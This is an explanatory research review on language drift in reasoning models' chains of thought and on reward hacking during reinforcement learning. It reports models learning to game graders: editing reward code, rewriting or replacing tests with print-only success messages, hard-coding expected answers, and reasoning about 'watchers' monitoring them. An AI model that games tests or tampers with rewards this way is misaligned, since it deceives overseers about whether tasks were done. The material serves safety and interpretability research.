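Language mixing also appeared in models after R1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5, also a finished model. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence and were more frequent where the reasoning was looping.

### Recurring words in OpenAI models' reasoning

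In their chains of thought, OpenAI's reasoning models use words such as "illusions", "disclaim", "vantage" and "marinade" where they make little sense. OpenAI doesn't normally publish the full chains of thought, but it has given access to Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who described them in a podcast interview. Techno 之王 (2026) summarizes the interview in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"). The words became much more frequent over training, until they were far more common than in normal English. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. In one chain of thought, the model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then continued with the problem.

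Other words acquired a fairly clear use. "Craft" tended to mark the step from private reasoning to the message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". Schoen argues that the reasoning develops shorthand, like a person's hurried notes on a phone, because nothing in training pushes it towards standard English.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint report by Apollo and OpenAI. They examined checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, from part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In five test scenarios, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at the early checkpoints and became more frequent later. The model also increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside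 the scenario.

Those words were difficult to find because none of them is odd in itself. "Illusions" and "disclaim" stand out when researchers compare word frequencies in the reasoning with those in ordinary web text, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many chains of thought to notice that "watchers" had taken on a new meaning. Measuring surprisal would probably not have revealed it either, since a common word in a grammatical sentence can be quite probable whatever it refers to.

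Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but in o3's reasoning "Redwood" similarly came to refer loosely to deception, evaluation or alignment. The word appeared more often than "OpenAI" across the five scenarios, and about once every 3,000 tokens in one of them. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognized an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to organizations such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not have been a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

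The subject matter of the reasoning changed along with the vocabulary. On alignment tests, the share of chains of thought that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the broader increase in discussion of grading and oversight, which also occurred in one scenario where the length stayed about the same. At 2%, mentions of being tested were common enough for reinforcement learning to find and amplify. The case for a new use of "watchers" is less clear, because the earliest of these checkpoints may already have had some reinforcement learning, and the published charts don't include the words' probability under the base model.

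Fine-tuning may be responsible for some of the strangest text. The released o3 sometimes repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" many times. Schoen later reported that these repetitions were much rarer before safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. Reinforcement learning for capabilities had changed the model's vocabulary and what words meant, but it had seldom produced the extreme loops. Anyone who compared only the pretrained and released models would have attributed the loops to reinforcement learning too.

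### A disputed measurement of legibility

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested how widespread unreadable reasoning was across 14 models. DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, three times each. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, then scored each chain of thought for illegibility.

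R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their chains of thought, then returned to fluent prose in the final answer. The average score was 4.30 for R1, 4.59 for R1-Zero and 3.78 for QwQ, and 29.4% of R1's chains of thought scored above 7. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

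Jose also tested whether the unreadable text contributed to the answers by cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold and making the models answer from the part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose concluded that the illegible portions help performance, and considered several explanations for them, including hidden messages, leftover patterns that no longer do anything, and accidents of training. But the cut also shortened the reasoning, which often lowers accuracy by itself. A fairer test would compare this drop with the drop from removing the same amount of readable text.

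DeepSeek published R1's weights, so many companies host the model. Jose's requests had gone to one of them, Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that Targon's server was faulty and ran Jose's code again with another host, Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the weights at the same reduced precision.

| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
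|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (the new run) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's reasoning averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. According to nostalgebraist, badly configured servers often make R1 lapse into nearly random words in both its reasoning and its final answers. Such text is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because it comes from a faulty calculation rather than from the distribution that training produced.

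Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still thought the results that suggest models make some use of illegible reasoning were interesting, and that the results for Qwen models may depend less on the choice of host. Jose had also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy went up or down as the reasoning became more legible.

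The two researchers were partly answering different questions. Jose argued that unreadable reasoning could help a model reach the right answer, even if readable reasoning would help more. The rerun bears on whether the model does better with readable reasoning, but it did not test whether unreadable reasoning is better than none. Still, nostalgebraist suspects that the random words from Targon were useless.

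A grader can also mistake unfamiliar text for nonsense. Jose acknowledged that GPT-4o had given some high illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Even in the rerun, the grader rated one chain of thought less legible partly because its notation might "confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES", a standard way of writing molecules as text. This objection is weaker against the evidence from OpenAI's models, because "disclaimer illusions" isn't technical notation and Schoen had read a great deal of this reasoning before judging most uses of such words too vague to interpret. But close reading can recover a meaning that a quick check would miss, as it did with "watchers".

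### Why some models' reasoning stays readable

The Claude models' reasoning may be legible because reinforcement learning doesn't have to make reasoning strange, or because Anthropic trained the strangeness away. According to participants in the dispute, Anthropic has said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to the reasoning of models before Claude 4.5, and that it fine-tuned later models on reasoning from the earlier ones. Schoen therefore doesn't accept Claude as evidence of what happens by default, and makes the same point about other models whose training is secret. Schoen thinks the meanings of words will drift unless developers act to prevent it.

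nostalgebraist replies that o3's reasoning is far stranger than that of many other developers' models, some of which are more capable. If so, models can score well on difficult tasks without this vocabulary, and o3's habits may be an accident of how OpenAI trained it. A theory that attributes every model's readable reasoning to hidden training would also be hard to refute. And training on reasoning text doesn't reliably make it more readable, since o3's safety training seems to have made the repetitions worse.

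To settle the matter, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, with and without pressure on the wording of its reasoning. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter experiment comes close. The drift appeared without the pressure, which favours Schoen's side, but the experiment measured only language mixing, so it could not detect words that lost their meaning while staying in the same language.

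### Rare word pairs in the text that users read

Complaints about odd wording now extend to ordinary answers. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and added essays and some chats from five small open models. They counted pairs of adjacent words that never occur in comparable human text, using film subtitles for the chats, StackExchange posts for the coding sessions, and nearly 3,000 student essays for the essays. All nine recent models used more of these pairs than people did. The models also more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally takes a living one, such as an asymmetry that "bites".

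A word pair can be missing from a collection and still make sense. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote that every behavioural test "was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so many of them would understand this compressed jargon. Film subtitles also only roughly resemble conversations with a chatbot, which probably explains some of the excess.

The researchers reduced the effect of subject matter by translating each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. The recent models' original sentences contained more unattested pairs than the translations. Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, so it would presumably lower the count for human writing too. But the difference was small or absent for the Llama models and for the pretrained version of Olmo 3, an open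 model with 7 billion parameters, so translation alone can't explain the large differences in the recent models.

Olmo's developers publish several versions of the model, so it can also be compared at different stages of training. The differences grew from the pretrained model to the chat model and again to the reasoning model, where they were as large as in the leading commercial models. This shows that training after pretraining made the wording less ordinary, but it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because that training also included supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model also wrote only essays. The trend can reverse between versions of a model, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text harder for people to read.

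Clark and colleagues suspect that developers' pressure for short outputs is one cause. To test this, they used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most descriptions had two correct wordings, one slightly shorter than the other, for example because it left out an optional "that". The researchers varied both the length penalty and the KL penalty.

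Without a KL penalty, the model left out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time by the end of every run that penalized length. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the preference for the shorter form grew more gradually as the length penalty increased. In both cases, the preference carried over to similar phrases with an optional "that" which had not appeared in training. Only one of four unrelated constructions showed it, and only without the KL penalty.

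In the runs with neither penalty, the model's preference for the short form ended anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed, though each setting had only three seeds. Both forms were correct and earned the same reward. Presumably one form appeared more often in the better-scoring rollouts by chance, and repeated updates compounded that accident. Both forms are common English that a chat model would already write, so the result is sharpening, but it shows how a run can entrench a habit that the reward doesn't favor. Controlled studies of language drift examine the same process over longer training.

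A length penalty doesn't explain all shorthand. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with such a penalty, and the model's reasoning becomes more clipped as it goes on. But when V3.2 abbreviated animal names in a logic puzzle, it shortened "Fish" to "Fs", which takes two tokens instead of one. Its reasoning has also included the Chinese characters 也不知到 in place of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters sound the same, and people easily confuse them when typing Chinese by pronunciation, so the model most likely learned the mistake from human writing.

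## Language drift under controlled conditions

In small experiments, unlike with deployed models, researchers can choose the starting model and the reward. They have studied language drift this way since 2017.

### Models that learn to talk to each other

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each model first imitated 5,808 human negotiations, then practised against another model and was rewarded according to the value of the items it won. When the researchers updated both models, the conversations diverged from human language. They report this in one sentence, without examples or measurements. The divergence probably occurred because the reward depended only on the deal, so the models could use any wording that got the right response from their partner.

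The researchers therefore kept one model fixed and added an update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. With these precautions, the English changed very little. The learning model's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86 (about 0.07 nats per token), and some of that increase may reflect a different bargaining strategy.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured the drift in a guessing game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener tries to pick the right one. The speaker began as a model trained on human captions, and earned a reward when the listener, which was learning at the same time, chose correctly. The table gives the average log probability of the speaker's messages under a separate pretrained language model, and the share of correct choices on difficult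 pairs.

| Speaker | Log probability | Training partner correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Trained by reward, no KL penalty | −442 | 82% | 62% |
| Trained by reward, with KL penalty | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Chooses among 20 captions from the frozen model | −10.0 | 83% | 86% |

Without the penalty, the speaker wrote messages such as "it is camping camping", but with many more repeats. The longest human caption had 25 words. At that length, a log probability of −442 is 17.7 nats per word, more than twice the 7.9 nats for a uniform guess over the 2,685-word vocabulary. This small language model evidently did not assign higher probability to words as they repeated, as larger models do, so the whole message remained improbable.

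The last row of the table shows results from the same game for a speaker with a fixed captioning model. Reinforcement learning trained only the part of the speaker that chose among the model's captions. The messages stayed close to ordinary captions, and people understood them better than messages from the speakers trained directly by reward. However, the part that chose captions could compare the two scenes, while the speakers trained directly by reward saw only the target, so the higher accuracy doesn't come entirely from keeping the captioning model fixed.

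Selection did not prevent every kind of drift. One speaker that chose among captions from the frozen model used "tree" to mean the ground. In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. When both the speaker and listener could also adjust how they processed images, the listener picked the right scene 96% of the time, while people did so 88% of the time. In one example, the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, but the listener still picked the right one because the two models had attached some extra meaning to the sentence. As with "watchers" in o3's reasoning, surprisal would not reveal the new meaning.

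### Reward plotted against drift

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) examined how much drift a given gain in reward requires. In the main test, one model translates French into English and a second translates the English into German. Training uses only French and German sentences, so the English in the middle can get worse without lowering the reward. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

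| Method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the policy's weights. Periodically, it replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the original model. In this test, it kept 2.1 of the 2.4 points that ordinary reinforcement learning gained in German, with no loss of English, so most of the drift was unnecessary for the reward.

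The researchers also trained LLaMA-7B, a larger language model, to answer technical questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its first-attempt success on a programming test from 11.0% to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0% and reached a slightly higher reward. They recommend plotting reward against drift throughout training, because a comparison at one arbitrary stopping point can favour either method.

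### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to explain why reasoning models drift, including the unreadable text that *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported in deployed models. They treat human language as a probability distribution over pairs of reasoning and answer, and define drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model:

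drift = average over human texts of [ln human(text) − ln model(text)]

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem states that rewarding only the final answer permits unlimited drift. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a policy can write anything before a correct answer without losing reward. Their proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning followed by the best answer. As the second policy's share grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of nearly all human reasoning approaches zero. The theorem covers any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no training algorithm would follow.

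The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowers the surprisal of the example texts, including their reasoning. The theorem assumes that the distribution behind the examples gives every human text some probability, so a model that made human text vanishingly improbable would also do badly on the examples. The limit may be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio of any text's probability in human language to its probability in the example distribution. Real training also uses a finite set of examples, which does not directly constrain the probabilities of texts outside the set. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

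According to the third theorem, a cap on drift also caps the reward. The best possible policy always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes answer wrongly, so this policy gives some human texts a probability of zero, which makes its drift infinite. Any policy with finite drift still gives wrong answers some probability, so mixing in a little of the best possible policy raises its reward. If the original policy already had the highest reward its cap allowed, the mixture must exceed the cap.

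### What the definition counts as drift

The third theorem does not show that high reward requires strange text. The definition averages over human texts, so drift grows when the model stops producing something that people write. It says little about what the model writes instead. Two imaginary policies illustrate the difference:

- The first writes one plain, correct English solution to a question with probability 0.999999, and otherwise writes as people do. Its drift is about 13.8 nats, and would be infinite if it always wrote that solution.
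- The second writes gibberish half the time and ordinary human text the other half. Its drift is only about 0.69 nats.

Drift in this sense measures forgetting, as Sullivan and Koller themselves point out, rather than new behaviour.

It is also possible to calculate how much drift a high reward requires. Suppose people answer a question correctly with probability h and a policy answers wrongly with probability e. The earlier formula for event rates then gives the smallest possible drift:

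h ln(h ÷ (1 − e)) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h) ÷ e)

As before, a policy reaches the minimum drift by keeping the proportions of human writing within each group, so every solution it produces is one that a person might have written. If people are right 95% of the time, a policy that is right 99% of the time needs a drift of only 0.04 nats. Cutting its errors to one in a million takes 0.49 nats, and one in a trillion takes 1.18. The drift grows without limit, as the theorem implies, but the extra reward soon becomes negligible. If people succeed only once in 100 attempts, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 4.5 nats.

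Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers, and that they have not shown how steeply reward rises with drift on real tasks. They argue that the theorem still matters for problems that people can't solve. On such problems, human-like reasoning is mostly wrong, so a policy that keeps this reasoning but answers correctly must have changed what the words mean. But a policy could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words. For example, a new proof is improbable as human text because nobody has thought of it, but mathematicians may still be able to read it.

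### An experiment on school mathematics

The theorems show what reward permits, so Sullivan and Koller ran an experiment to see when drift occurs. They expected it mainly on tasks new to the model, where the policy has to find new behaviour and may pick up new wording as it does. On tasks the model can already do, they expected reinforcement learning to make its existing behaviour more common, in line with RL's Razor, the theory that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the base model.

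Three pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. Each model had five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning, with different random seeds. The reinforcement learning used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only the final answer.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each solution at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small chat models then guessed the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The last column of the table gives the area under the curve of differences between the two methods. A negative value means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

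| Pretrained model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% (8%) | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% (3%) | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% (61%) | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The pretrained models often answered the question and then invented and answered new ones. Only the last answer counted towards the reward, but the figures in brackets also include cases where the first answer was correct. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain could come from learning to stop after the first answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to solve problems they had usually got wrong. Legibility was lower only for Llama and Gemma, as Sullivan and Koller had predicted. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave almost the same differences: −0.28, −0.18 and 0.01. Replacing the models' reasoning with reasoning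 from another question made their answers much less probable, so the models did use their reasoning.

The experiment's main weakness is that it compares models trained by reinforcement learning only with fine-tuned models, not with the models before training. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate clear, human-written solutions, which probably made their reasoning easier to follow. The same negative differences would appear if fine-tuning had improved legibility and reinforcement learning had left it unchanged.

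The published examples also show only mild drift. Most of the text from reinforcement learning is ordinary English with muddled references. In one solution, Llama calls the $100 price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog". In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23" and still reaches the right answer. A pretrained model of this size could easily make the same mistakes. The researchers don't report the solutions' surprisal under the pretrained model or a KL divergence.

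Solving the task also doesn't count as discovery, which requires that the base model fail in every feasible sample. The policies trained on groups of 64 or 128 samples per question. At Llama's initial success rate of 2%, a group of 64 would contain about 1.3 correct answers on average. Some problems may have been far harder, but without large-sample tests of the pretrained models, the results are compatible with training having made solutions the models could already produce more likely.

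With only three models, it's also hard to attribute the pattern to novelty. Qwen differs from the other two in size and training data as well as initial ability. Gemma started with the lowest accuracy but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller say Gemma succeeded too rarely to get enough signal to move far, which would mean that drift is greatest at some middle level of difficulty. Training one model on tasks of graded difficulty would test that better.

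Sullivan and Koller also tested whether different seeds drift in the same direction. They repeated the legibility test, using as readers the other four models with the same starting point and training method. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning were less legible to each other than the fine-tuned ones were, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. The Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning were more legible to each other, with a difference of +0.56. The researchers conclude that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own way of writing. If so, even a model with the same training may be a poor monitor of another's reasoning. But reasoning that is unclear to every reader would produce the same result, and the fine-tuned models would naturally be legible to each other because they had all learned from the same human solutions.

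Sullivan and Koller acknowledge the limits of using three small models and one dataset, and they have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

### Comparisons with the starting model

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model before and after training it on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answers. To test the reasoning, they removed any statement of the answer and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself if the two guesses agreed.

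Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a matrix puzzle, for example, the policy became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Such text is hard to use because it leaves out the steps, though its wording may be ordinary. Sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. This fits poorly with the idea that drift grows with the amount of new ability, although the researchers had left out tasks that the starting model always failed.

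Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy did not need the reasoning on many of these tasks. When they retrained the model to answer immediately, accuracy stayed about the same on tasks where the reasoning had become both insufficient and unimportant to the answer. If the policy did not need the reasoning, the reward would have done little to preserve it.

Adding sufficiency to the reward made the reasoning easier to follow and left accuracy about the same. The gain remained with paraphrases of the question removed, so the policy had not simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning. This shows that an actual training run can make reasoning more readable without a measurable loss of accuracy. It doesn't contradict the third theorem, which concerns the best possible reward at each level of drift. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a small experiment in the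 other direction, in which rewarding unusual reasoning failed to produce text that was both strange and useful.

Experiments on the language of reasoning also report how often the starting model showed the behaviour. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model through training on English mathematics problems. Language mixing rose from 25% to 100%. GRPO made mixed-language responses more common because they scored higher on average than other responses to the same problem. This is sharpening, since the starting model already mixed languages often.

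Drift can also move towards text that is more likely under the base model. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that models trained on problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian went back to reasoning in the main language of their pretraining. As in DeepSeek's test, an added reward can prevent this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites work on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy.

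A reward for reasoning in a particular language still depends on what the starting model can do. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning in the language of their training prompts, but only where the starting model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. The rewarded models reasoned in the prompt's language in 94.9% of rollouts.

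## Exploits of tests, timers and reward code

When a program computes the reward, a policy can sometimes earn it without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that grade its code. Researchers can define such exploits exactly and count them before and after training, which is harder with odd wording or unclear reasoning.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gives the clearest count of such exploits. It tests whether learning minor forms of cheating leads a model to more serious ones. The researchers trained a language model in a series of settings that each rewarded some form of cheating. In an early setting, the model earned reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. They then tested the model in a setting not used in training, where it could edit a copy of the code that computed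 its reward.

The model trained on the cheating settings edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the helpful model's true rate was probably below 0.003%, which would make the other model's rate at least 45 times as high.

The base rate of tampering was zero in a large sample. Direct reward can't explain the increase, because the model never trained in the setting where it could edit its reward. Transfer from related behaviour is the only one of the four routes to a rare output that fits this result. When Anthropic retrained the model not to flatter users, the tampering rate fell substantially but not to zero, as one would expect if flattery and tampering depend partly on the same weights.

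Transfer made tampering frequent enough to find, but still uncommon. A run with 1,000 rollouts per step would encounter a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of rollouts about once every 33 steps, and one that occurs in 0.14% more than once a step. If training had continued in the last setting and rewarded the edits, ordinary amplification could then have made them more frequent.

The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a private space for reasoning, so the rate is weak evidence about deployed models. The 0.14% also includes edits to reward code made for any reason, and the rate of deliberate cheating was lower. The reward function returned −10 for everything, and in the published transcripts the model often treats this as a fault, so many of the edits were attempts to repair it rather than to earn more reward.

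### A few demonstrations of cheating

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, the exploit never became common because no training rewarded it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an exploit and tested how much the policy's earlier training mattered. In its puzzle, a model must combine four numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, such as 57. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the test that checks the answer, and it earns the reward if the test passes. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers checked every answer against the original puzzle, so they could count exploits exactly.

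They first trained eight models with GRPO and no demonstrations. Six improved at the puzzle without learning to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, and the 3-billion-parameter model eventually did so in about 60% of its answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) passed because o4-mini had cheated. After this fine-tuning, the models still exploited the test at a rate close to zero, but most learned to exploit it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to exploit the test without the demonstrations, ended with an exploit rate of 96% when it always chose the most likely token and 85% with ordinary sampling. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, the model's exploit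 rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, which shows that the cheating demonstrations caused the difference, rather than fine-tuning itself.

The base rate of the exploit was small, though the paper gives no exact figure. A model that cheated at the 1.2% rate found in the examples it was trained on would produce about three exploits in each step of 256 rollouts. At a tenth of that rate, it would produce one about every three steps. Reinforcement learning could therefore have found the exploit by chance and amplified it. The experiment can't show whether the exploit was slightly too rare for the run to find or a million times too rare in the six models that did not cheat without demonstrations.

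The demonstrations also influenced which exploit a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no demonstrations, changed the target instead. In one published answer, it fails to reach 57, gives an expression that equals 175, and writes 175 as the target. That looks more like a confused attempt than a plan to cheat. The base model may have made the same mistake fairly often, but Khalifa and colleagues don't report the rate.

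The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B exploited the test less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on the full set, which contained roughly 190 cheating solutions. It did so about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, 100 of them cheating. This makes sense if fine-tuning teaches a model to cheat at about the rate found in its examples, although the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions.

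The tendency carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The researchers showed the models some of the tests for each exercise, and a language model judged whether solutions that passed them had cheated. The share that had cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models cheated by copying expected answers into the program, which the puzzle had never rewarded. The fine-tuning caused part of the rise, but Qwen3-8B's share was only 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The base rates were low, but somewhat uncertain because the judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with people's.

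### Why the starting rate does not fix the timing

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a higher starting rate of exploits doesn't always bring an earlier takeover, even though one might expect it to if demonstrations matter because they make an exploit more frequent at the start. They recorded 325 runs, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In one setting, a model could supply its own version of the function that ran the tests, and in the other, it could write a program that worked only on the examples in the problem. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were exploits.

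Few studies have measured exploit rates before training as thoroughly as Deng and colleagues did. They drew 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems in the setting with replaceable tests, and 256 for each of 950 problems in the other setting. The first set, about a million samples, is large enough to detect average rates as low as a few per million. The rates were above zero and differed between policies, but the paper shows them only in charts.

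One policy took longer to reach onset than another that had a lower starting rate. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem or the learning rate. Onset also varied by chance between runs with identical settings. When the researchers used five such runs to predict the median onset of five more, the average error was 24%.

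An exploit that starts out rarer can still become common sooner if its odds grow faster. One that starts at 0.1% of rollouts and whose odds grow by 10% a step takes about 72 steps to reach half of all rollouts. One that starts at 1% but whose odds grow by only 5% a step takes about 94 steps. The time depends only logarithmically on the starting rate, while halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time.

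The definition of an exploit may also contribute. In the setting with replaceable tests, Deng and colleagues count some failed attempts as exploits, such as a program that fails even the weak tests it supplies. These attempts earn only a small reward for compiling, not the much larger one for passing tests. If a policy started with many such attempts and few that worked, training would discourage most of the attempts counted in its starting exploit rate.

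Growth also depends on how often honest solutions earn the same reward. Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the exploits. Using more rollouts per problem also led to earlier onset, probably because rare exploits appeared sooner. However, the researchers measured onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as a step with 16, so earlier onset doesn't mean that the exploit took over after fewer samples.

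To predict onset, the researchers built a simulator that tracks three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws outcomes from these probabilities and adjusts them according to the rewards, including the probabilities for problems it didn't draw. They fitted it to 10 runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight sets of training choices. The average error was 11%, less than half the error from using five real runs. (With the lowest learning rate, both methods had no error at all, presumably because no run reached onset before training ended.)

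The simulator's accuracy suggests that amplification and transfer between problems explain much of the timing. But the simulator doesn't explain how a policy could discover an exploit that its base model never sampled, because it replaces any starting rate measured as zero with a small positive number. Every exploit in the simulation therefore starts with some chance of being sampled.

Khalifa and colleagues compared models that had been shown a few examples of cheating with models shown none, and found a large difference in whether exploits took over. Deng and colleagues compared policies that already produced exploits at some rate, and found that this rate was a poor guide to when exploits took over. Together, the studies suggest that an exploit must be frequent enough to appear during the run, but that its growth then depends heavily on the rewards and training choices. An exploit that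 appears may still not grow, since Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever exploited the test after being shown the same cheating demonstrations. According to Deng and colleagues, an earlier study, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), found that an exploit's initial frequency is informative about onset. The results are compatible if the frequency helps to predict onset but doesn't determine it.

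### A rewriting strategy that failed and one that worked

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems, and both models changed from one way of exploiting the tests to another. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests. The models could replace the test function, although the prompt never told them to.

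Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the tests, but most replacements earned no extra reward because the models had written real checks, often with wrong expected answers, and their own programs failed those checks. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with functions that printed a success message and checked nothing. By the end of training, Phi exploited the tests in 99.9% of its answers and Llama in 78.9%.

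Test replacement in general therefore had a high base rate, but Wu and Tang don't report how often the models wrote print-only tests at the start. The published code suggests that such tests were close to what the models already wrote. At step 5, both models' replacement tests run a few real checks and then print that all tests passed. The later versions print much the same message without the checks. Most of the extra surprisal would come at the point where the model skips the first check, because the models already wrote text much like the rest.

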